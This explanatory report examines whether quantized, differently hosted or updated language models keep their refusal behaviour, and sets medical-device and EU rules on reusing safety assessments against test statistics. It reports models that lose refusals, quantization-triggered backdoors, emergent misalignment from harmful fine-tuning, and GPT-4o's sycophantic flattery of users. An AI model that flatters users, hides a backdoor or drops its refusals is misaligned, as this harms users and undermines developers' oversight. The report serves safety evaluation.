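Two widely used 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, choose the rounded values with the help of sample data. Another common option is GGUF, a file format for running models locally that comes in several levels of precision. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared all three on six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The study looked for builds (quantized copies) that an operator could approve by mistake, because refusals had fallen by at least 10 percentage points while measured quality had fallen by no more than 2:

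| Format | Builds | Fewer refusals, quality intact | Largest change in refusals, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The last column is based on a judge model's labels. Kadadekar flagged the builds using a different measure of refusal, which gave larger losses, including 13.6 points for the flagged 3-bit build. By that measure, the smallest Llama model lost 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, while one of its quality scores rose by more than 8 points. A Llama model with 3 billion weights lost 21 to 23 points, and a Mistral model with 7 billion lost 12 to 16.

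In the GGUF files, refusals changed little down to 4 bits, although Kadadekar rejected one of the six 4-bit builds after further safety checks. The quality scores did not reliably predict safety. The study compared each score with measures of refusal, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). In every comparison, quality and safety moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

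AWQ and GPTQ did far less damage in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), which reports the share of safe answers to harmful requests in English. For Gemma-7B, the share rose from 92.9 percent to 93.7 with AWQ and 93.4 with GPTQ. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 83.3 percent to 80.6 with AWQ and 78.7 with GPTQ, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Both models are larger than most of those that lost refusals in Kadadekar's tests, which may explain part of the difference.

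Other audits also disagree about the direction of the effect. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hong and others in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites a 2025 audit in which Kharinaev and others tested 66 quantized models and found that no method was consistently the safest.

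### Why two 4-bit copies can behave differently

Kaya made 4-bit copies of three models with 3 or 4 billion weights and gave each copy the same prompts as its original. In one test, the models were given the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and had to continue it. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful continuations 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. In the other test, the models wrote whole answers to 400 jailbreak prompts. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of them, compared with 45.0 percent for the original. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

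The Llama copy did not get better at recognizing harm. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, but handled plainly worded harmless requests as before.

To find out whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random ones. The results scattered in both directions and averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors pushed each model the other way, although neither reversal was statistically significant by itself. Halving or doubling the errors changed the effect roughly in proportion. If $R(W)$ is the rate of harmful answers with weights $W$, $E$ is the rounding error and $a$ is its scale, this is the pattern that a first-order approximation predicts:

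$$R(W + aE) \approx R(W) + a\, \nabla R(W) \cdot E$$

The last term depends on whether the errors line up with changes that affect refusal. Random errors are as likely to raise refusal as to lower it, so their average effect is near zero, but any single set can still have a large effect. The formula also explains how two copies with the same number of bits can differ. Kaya found that AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift but not Llama-3.2-3B's, and that the common 4-bit GGUF format shifted neither model.

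Studies of the same model and quantization method can therefore disagree. Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 percentage points less often after GPTQ quantization, while Kaya found that it complied with jailbreak prompts 5 points less often. They tested different builds, each with its own rounding errors, and used different prompts.

A check of general ability can't replace a test of refusals here either. When Kaya applied only half the rounding error to the Llama model, the likelihood it assigned to the original model's harmless answers barely changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points. Measurements inside the model were not much more helpful, since Kadadekar found that the direction associated with refusal stayed almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

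In Kaya's first test, between 65 and 93 percent of the 8-bit copies' replies differed from the original's in at least one token, and the judge's verdict changed for 3 to 10 percent of the prompts. The verdicts changed in both directions and nearly canceled out, so no model's rate of harmful answers shifted significantly. A changed verdict on one request is therefore poor evidence that quantization has weakened a model's safety, but a model with a stable average may still have stopped refusing a particular request.

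The size of the 4-bit effects is uncertain. When Kaya labeled a sample of Qwen2.5-3B's continuations by hand, the increase in harmful ones was 19.4 points (with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33), compared with 6.2 under the judge's labels. Most of these continuations were cut off at 128 tokens, and the judge often rated them harmless when they ended just as they began to comply. The study also covers only small models at temperature 0.

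Quantization can also trigger deliberate sabotage. Kaya cites work by Egashira and others, who built models that behave well at full precision but badly once quantized. Testing the published full-precision model would not reveal the sabotage.

### Batch size and answers at temperature zero

The same prompt often gets different answers at temperature 0, even though chance plays no part in picking tokens. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why. Computers round after every addition, so the result depends on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, each small number is lost to rounding and the sum stays at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

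A server splits up long sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch, because this is faster. The same batch size always gives the same result, but the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The same prompt sent twice can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities, because other people's requests have changed the order of the additions.

Thinking Machines measured this effect by asking a Qwen model with 235 billion weights about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then rewrote the programs so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten programs were slower, taking 42 seconds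 instead of 26 to process a batch of requests in a test on a smaller model.

Differences this small can change which token the model ranks first only when the top two are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared a small Qwen model's most probable tokens when it processed texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19 percent. At all 62, the scores of the top two tokens had been less than 0.05 apart. If only those two tokens were possible, a gap of 0.05 would mean probabilities of about 51 and 49 percent. Even so, if each token had an independent 0.19 percent chance of changing, 17 percent of 100-token answers would contain at least one change.

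A change in wording rarely turns a refusal into a harmful answer. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested three models with 1 to 3 billion weights at temperature 0 and varied the batch size. Under automatic scoring, 0.51 percent of the safety verdicts changed, compared with 0.14 percent of the verdicts on knowledge and reasoning questions. But a reviewer who read 63 of the changed cases found only 17 real changes in behavior. In most of the others, the scoring program had misclassified a reworded refusal. The corrected rate was about 0.16 percent.

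In a larger comparison of 15 models, the rate ranged from 0 to 2.39 percent, this time without manual correction. Safety verdicts were no more likely to change than other verdicts. Compliant answers became refusals in 159 cases and the reverse happened in 81, so average safety did not get worse. The best predictor of changed verdicts was how often a model's wording changed with the batch size (correlation 0.91).

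Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspicious cases from the small models, both on ordinary software and on software that adds numbers in a fixed order. The verdict changed in 22 cases on the ordinary software and in none on the fixed-order software, which supports Thinking Machines' explanation. These cases were chosen because their verdicts had changed before, so 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often verdicts change in general.

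Larsen's figures for temperature 0 look much higher, at 5 to 12 percent of requests, but they compare five runs instead of two, count partial compliance as a separate verdict and include judge errors. For Qwen 2.5, Larsen traced at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature 0 to the judge alone.

Failure rates as low as 0.16 percent are difficult to detect. If a failure has probability $q$ and a developer sends $n$ independent requests, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-q)^n$. A developer who sees none in 330 requests can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above 0.9 percent. Ruling out a rate of 0.16 percent takes nearly 1,900 requests. Kadadekar recommends testing the effect of quantization first, because that effect is usually much larger, and then testing refusals at the batch size and with the software that customers will use.

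### The same open model from different hosts

A customer who rents an open model from a hosting company usually can't see how the company runs it. The company may have quantized the weights, fine-tuned them or made a mistake in the decoding software. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect such differences from the answers alone. The customer sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the published model, collects several answers to each, and counts how many positions in two answers have the same character. If $A_{PP}$ is the average agreement between two answers from the trusted copy, $A_{QQ}$ the average between two from the host, and $A_{PQ}$ the average between one from each, the distance is proportional to

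$$D = A_{PP} + A_{QQ} - 2A_{PQ}$$

If both sources give the same distribution of answers, the three averages are equal apart from chance, and $D$ is near zero. If two trusted answers agree at 12 positions on average, two host answers at 14, and a trusted answer and a host answer at only 11, then $D$ is 4. To judge whether chance could produce a value this large, the customer can pool the answers, split them at random into two sets of the original sizes many times, and see how often $D$ is at least as large.

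In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to four Llama models at nine hosting companies. Of the 31 combinations of model and host, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The researchers accepted a host if it matched the model at either full or 16-bit precision, so they didn't penalize the common practice of rounding to 16 bits. Perplexity failed every test, and Amazon failed several. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed all of theirs. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together and disclosed this in the paper.

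Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers, and one of them, Together, had disclosed quantization but still passed. Customers could therefore learn little from a host's disclosures about which versions matched the original.

The test looks for any difference in the answers, not just worse answers. On programming tasks, hosts whose answers were statistically further apart also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the link was only moderate. Gao and colleagues used encyclopedia text, programming tasks and ordinary instructions and did not measure refusals, so it is unknown whether the 11 deviating versions were less safe. The test can also miss rare failures, since a host could change one answer in a thousand without visibly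 moving the averages.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the method to three unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known commercial models, using difficult science and mathematics questions and two collections of harmful requests. On the science and mathematics questions, answers from one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 were statistically distinguishable from those of OpenAI's own service. The study used a looser threshold than Gao and colleagues, one that would flag a faithful reseller by chance in about one comparison in 20. But a second method, which identifies models by characteristic features of their answers, flagged the same two models.

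Hosts can also change their software after a customer has checked them. The test by Gao and colleagues can compare a host's current answers with its earlier ones. A full check cost less than a dollar for most of the models they examined.

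## The case for and against presuming that an updated model resembles its assessed predecessor

A customer who checks a hosting company's model once and then keeps using it presumes that later versions will behave like the one that passed. Regulators and developers presume the same when they let old test results count for a changed product. In medicine, US regulators have detailed rules for when this is allowed.

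### Substantial equivalence in medical devices

To sell a lower-risk medical device in the United States, a manufacturer usually files a 510(k) notice with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market (Today's Medical Developments, 2011).

After clearance, the manufacturer can make many changes without filing again. Federal regulation requires a new 510(k) only for a major change in the device's intended use or a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". According to the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the agency and manufacturers have sometimes interpreted "major" and "significant" differently. In 2011, the FDA tried to replace its 1997 guidance on when to file, but it withdrew the new text after Congress ordered it to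 reconsider (RAPS, 2016).

A companion document, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), limits the presumption by having the manufacturer compare each new version with the device that the FDA last cleared, not with the version just before it. This guards against slow drift, and would do the same for language models. Suppose a company accepts any update that raises a model's harmfulness rate by less than 1 percentage point, and each of five updates raises it by 0.8 points. Every update passes when compared with its immediate predecessor, but the second is already 1.6 points worse than the original and would fail if compared with it.

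When the manufacturer releases several changes together, it assesses them separately and in combination. OpenAI assessed its April 2025 GPT-4o update this way but did not test for sycophancy.

A manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety, even if all routine tests succeed. The FDA also notes that software failures tend to be systematic, so traditional statistics can't give their probability. When a manufacturer can't estimate the probability of harm, it should judge the risk by severity alone.

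A manufacturer usually doesn't have to file for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity or only restores the device to its cleared specification, but it still has to check the change for side effects.

### Similar models under the EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies a related idea to AI. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

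A signatory has to assess a model's "systemic" risks before release. The Code names four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Signatories also have to look for others, and the examples they must consider include risks to public mental health. For each risk, a signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

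- The signatory doesn't foresee a materially different way for the model to cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The signatory knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safety measures that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has risen.

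A model that qualifies needs no independent outside evaluators, and the signatory doesn't have to publish a summary of its risk report.

The clause suits a company that trains a large model and smaller siblings at the same time. *The EU Code of Practice* gives an example in which a company has shown that Claude Opus is safe and has given Claude Sonnet similar protections, so it can rely partly on the Opus work for Sonnet. This is reasonable for dangerous abilities, because a weaker model can seldom do what a stronger one can't, and low benchmark scores are evidence that a model is weaker.

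An updated model, however, may be as capable as its predecessor but less safe. In *SafeTune*, the medically tuned Llama model's refusals fell by about a third, while its medical exam score fell by only 1.9 points. A condition under which lower scores count as safer would not have detected the drop in refusals. The other two conditions depend on what the developer foresees or knows. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be subtle, so an update like it could satisfy both. The Code does ask signatories to allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

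The reference model must have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. An older model can therefore serve as the reference without having had a full assessment under the Code, provided that the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The FDA makes a comparable exception for devices sold before May 28, 1976.

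The Code also requires a signatory to complete a new full assessment before releasing a deliberate change to a model already in use, if the change materially undermines the earlier case for the model's safety. The Code lists further post-training, additional tools and more computing power at run time as changes that could do this. The signatory can reuse the parts of the old assessment that still apply. It also runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a set time or amount of training.

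Much depends on how "materially" is interpreted, as with "significantly" in the US rule. The European Commission says signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by its AI Office, to apply the Code coherently.

### What developers recheck

In May 2025, OpenAI described its own graduated system for testing ChatGPT updates. It gave every candidate the same basic tests, but checked only "potentially frontier models" for severe risks such as bioweapons. It reserved red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, for those models and for ones that opened up risky new uses. When it made an ordinary update to GPT-4o, OpenAI could therefore rely on earlier results for the gravest risks.

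OpenAI concluded from the sycophantic update that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", but it did not promise to repeat every test for every update.

Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, reached version 3.1 in April 2026, with two clarifications that Anthropic (2026) described as minor. Under this policy, the company writes risk reports that explain why it continues to develop and deploy its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes two cases that require additional oversight. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the decision to proceed rests partly on a judgment of marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic's models add to existing risk. An outside party reviews the report if both the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted.

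Neither condition depends on how much a model has changed since its last assessment. Anthropic is stricter about one kind of small change. After the complaints about Claude Code, it promised to test every edit to that tool's system prompt on each model.

### An argument in three premises

The argument for presuming similarity has three premises:

1. Small changes to a model have small effects on its behavior.
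2. If a small change does have a large effect, the tests that developers run on updates will reveal it.
3. If the tests miss it, the developer will find the problem and reverse the change soon after release.

The presumption doesn't need each premise to hold every time. Suppose that 5 percent of updates have a large harmful effect, tests miss 20 percent of those, and developers are slow to find 10 percent of what the tests miss. Then only one update in 1,000 does lasting harm:

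$$0.05 \times 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.001$$

But the last two figures are unlikely to be independent. A developer that hasn't thought to test for a behavior probably isn't monitoring for it after release. If developers are slow to find half of what their tests miss, the result is five times as high. OpenAI's update had a similar shared weakness, because the company trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to judge it.

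### The size of a change and the size of its effect

Several cases contradict the first premise. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate to 88.8 percent, and one pass over the harmless Alpaca data raised it to 31.8 percent. But many small changes had little effect. GGUF copies with at least 4 bits per weight changed refusal rates by no more than 2.7 percentage points, and the Codex team found that two months of prompt edits had not affected performance.

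The first-order approximation for rounding errors also applies to other small changes in a model's weights, and it helps to explain the difference. If $\delta$ is the change and $g$ the gradient of the harmfulness rate, which points in the direction that raises the rate fastest, the effect is approximately

$$\Delta R \approx g \cdot \delta = \lVert g \rVert\, \lVert \delta \rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two. If $\delta$ points in a random direction among $n$ weights, $\cos\varphi$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a model with 7 billion weights, a random change therefore has about 84,000 times less effect than an equally large change that points straight along $g$.

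Rounding errors are closer to random changes, although Kaya's experiments show that they can happen to move the weights in a direction that affects refusal. Training moves the weights in a direction set by the training data, and training on ten examples of compliance with harmful requests moves them in a very bad one. A developer can therefore infer little about a change's effect from its size without also knowing something about its direction.

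Developers often know something about the risk of an update. They don't normally train on sabotaged code or poisonous recipes, and Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment only when at least 75 percent of the coding examples were insecure. This is a strong reason to doubt that the emergent misalignment experiments apply to ordinary updates, because most used datasets that no company would choose for a product. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the loss of refusals, which also followed training on ordinary instructions. But that loss varied, and Llama-2 gave unsafe answers to at most 0.19 percent of harmful requests after training on the ORCA instructions.

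Some of the spread is also predictable. The distance that Li and colleagues measured between a question and the training data can help a developer decide where to test, though it doesn't help determine whether the data is harmful. Sycophancy in GPT-4o was foreseeable because OpenAI had already been discussing it.

According to the FDA's software guidance, a change to one part of a program is less likely to affect the others if the code was built in planned modules, while loosely structured code carries a greater risk of side effects. A language model's weights have no such boundaries between subjects. Training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on questions unrelated to programming.

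### What a test can detect

The second premise is partly a matter of sample size. When a model fails none of $n$ independent test requests, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For the 330 requests in Qi and colleagues' test set, the limit is about 0.9 percent. If a product received a million such requests a day, the model could still answer about 9,000 of them.

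The requests in a real test set are rarely independent, because a model that answers one question about fraud is likelier to answer the next. With groups of $m$ related requests and a correlation $\rho$ within each group, the test is worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent requests. Qi and colleagues' set has 30 requests in each category. If the correlation were 0.1, an invented but modest value, the 330 requests would count as about 85, and the limit would rise to 3.5 percent.

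Comparing two versions takes more prompts. If the old model has a failure rate of $p_1$ and the new one $p_2$, the number of independent prompts needed for each model is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate before the ten-example attack was 1.8 percent. To detect a doubling to 3.6 percent, a developer would need about 1,270 prompts per model. With 330 prompts per model, the chance of detecting the doubling is about 30 percent. Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because differences in how hard the requests are to refuse then affect both scores.

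The same formula supports the second premise when effects are large. About 30 prompts per model would be enough to detect the rise from 5.5 to 31.8 percent after training on Alpaca, so a developer who runs any reasonable test of refusals will notice the worst losses.

The numbers grow again when a developer tests many behaviors. With 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

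$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

even if the update has changed nothing. Employees who see false alarms with most updates may start to dismiss real ones. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent by 20, but then detecting the doubling takes about 2,400 prompts per model for each behavior. The European Commission lists large enough samples and statistical power among the signs of a sound evaluation, but the Code sets no figure for either.

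None of these calculations helps with a behavior that no test covers. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, which means that $n$ was zero. A model that fails a share $r$ of relevant prompts passes zero of them without a failure with probability

$$(1-r)^0 = 1$$

whatever $r$ is, so the result is equally likely for a harmless model and a very sycophantic one. Adding more mathematics questions or more forbidden requests doesn't change this. Each additional prompt narrows the uncertainty about the kind of prompt it represents, and none of those prompts asked the model to approve of a bad decision.

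The same problem can arise even when the developer tests for the behavior. The GPT-4o model trained partly on poisonous fish recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when a question mentioned a fishing trip, but it would have appeared safe on ten thousand questions about a road trip. In the cases that most weaken the second premise, developers had enough prompts to detect an effect of that size, but those prompts didn't elicit it.

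### How quickly failures come to light

The incidents in products give mixed support to the third premise:

| Failure | Time in use |
|---|---|
| Grok's outdated instructions, July 2025 | 16 hours |
| Length limits in Claude Code, April 2026 | 4 days |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, April 2025 | about 5 days |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code, spring 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude's routing error, August to September 2025 | 44 days |

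Grok's praise of Hitler was public and unmistakable. The routing error was much harder to notice because it at first affected only 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. An error that affects a small share of answers does less harm per day, but it can last much longer.

Even a fast reversal comes after the harm has begun. Some ChatGPT users asked the sycophantic version about medication and delusions before OpenAI withdrew it.

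The times in the table also skew short, because a failure gets an end date only after someone has found it. Any subtle fault that nobody has noticed yet is missing from the table, and including it would raise the average.

Developers can't always reverse a change either. The publisher of an open model can't recall downloaded copies, and ChatGPT's mentions of goblins persisted in GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had removed the reward that encouraged them.

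Developers still have good reason to rely partly on users, because they can't write a test for every change in tone and some problems become visible only when millions of people ask their own questions. OpenAI concluded that its evaluations would sometimes lag behind what it learned in practice. This justifies monitoring a new version closely, but it justifies presuming that the version resembles its predecessor only where a few days of bad answers are tolerable.

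### The missing denominator

The strongest reply to all these cases is that people recorded them because they went wrong. Nobody writes a postmortem about an update that changed nothing important. If developers release $N$ updates, a share $f$ of them have large harmful effects, and the public learns of a share $v$ of those, the number of known failures is

$$K = N f v \quad \text{and therefore} \quad f = \frac{K}{N v}$$

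Suppose there are five known failures. If they come from 500 updates and half of all failures become public, 2 percent of updates fail. If they come from 50 updates and only a fifth of failures become public, half of all updates fail. A list of incidents, however long and well documented, can't show which is true.

Few relevant counts exist. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and only one full rollback is on record for that period. If the rolled-back version is among the five, the observed failure rate is 20 percent, but with so few updates the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 72 percent.

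The count is also biased in both directions. OpenAI published it because an update had failed, which makes the rate look too high. But an update that wasn't rolled back may still have changed behavior. Without a test for sycophancy, OpenAI could have missed a smaller increase in an earlier update. Developers may have stopped other bad updates before release, which would be evidence that their tests work, but they rarely report this.

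Experiments that test a whole set of changes, whatever the outcome, give better denominators for particular kinds of change:

| Change | Cases examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization to small models in three formats | 45 builds | 9 lost at least 10 points of refusals with quality intact |
| Hosting of four Llama models | 31 combinations | 11 gave measurably different answers |
| Added safety layer, later version | 6 models | 2 significantly safer, 4 without significant change |

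Seven of the nine bad builds were among the 11 that used AWQ or GPTQ, which is too many to presume similarity for builds of that kind. None of the 22 GGUF builds with at least 4 bits per weight was bad. The hosting figure counts any difference in the answers, including harmless ones. These results suggest that the presumption is much safer for some kinds of change than for others, but they don't measure how often a large developer's ordinary update goes wrong.

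A proper estimate would need a list of all updates over some period, with the same broad tests run before and after each one. Outsiders can rarely run such a study on commercial models, because companies change them under a fixed name and withdraw old versions, as OpenAI did with chatgpt-4o-latest.

### The cost of reassessment

Repeating every evaluation after each update would take a lot of time. The EU Code suggests giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and methods. If OpenAI had done this for each of GPT-4o's five major updates, one after another, the evaluations would have taken at least 100 business days, or about five months. Users would have waited longer for improvements, and evaluators would have had less time for new models with more dangerous abilities.

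Let $f$ again be the share of updates with a large harmful effect, $d$ the chance that a check would detect one, $H$ the harm avoided by detecting it, and $C$ the cost of the check, including delay. The check is worth its cost if

$$f\,d\,H > C$$

With $f$ at 2 percent and $d$ at 50 percent, a check is worthwhile only if the harm would cost more than 100 times as much as the check. That might rule out a month of evaluation to catch a change in tone, but not a few hundred automated prompts. Gao and colleagues' comparison of a hosted model with the original cost less than a dollar in most cases. A low failure rate is therefore a better argument against a full reassessment than against testing at all.

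Delaying a safety fix can cause harm. If OpenAI had needed a month of evaluation before editing GPT-4o's system prompt to curb the sycophancy, users would have kept the worse version in the meantime. The FDA's rules accept some delay, since a manufacturer that changes a device to significantly reduce a known risk will probably need a new clearance. But the manufacturer can usually restore the cleared version without a new clearance, and the closest equivalent in AI is returning to a previous model.

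Exempting every repair from reassessment would go too far, because Anthropic's attempt to fix Claude's sampling code in August 2025 exposed a deeper compiler bug.
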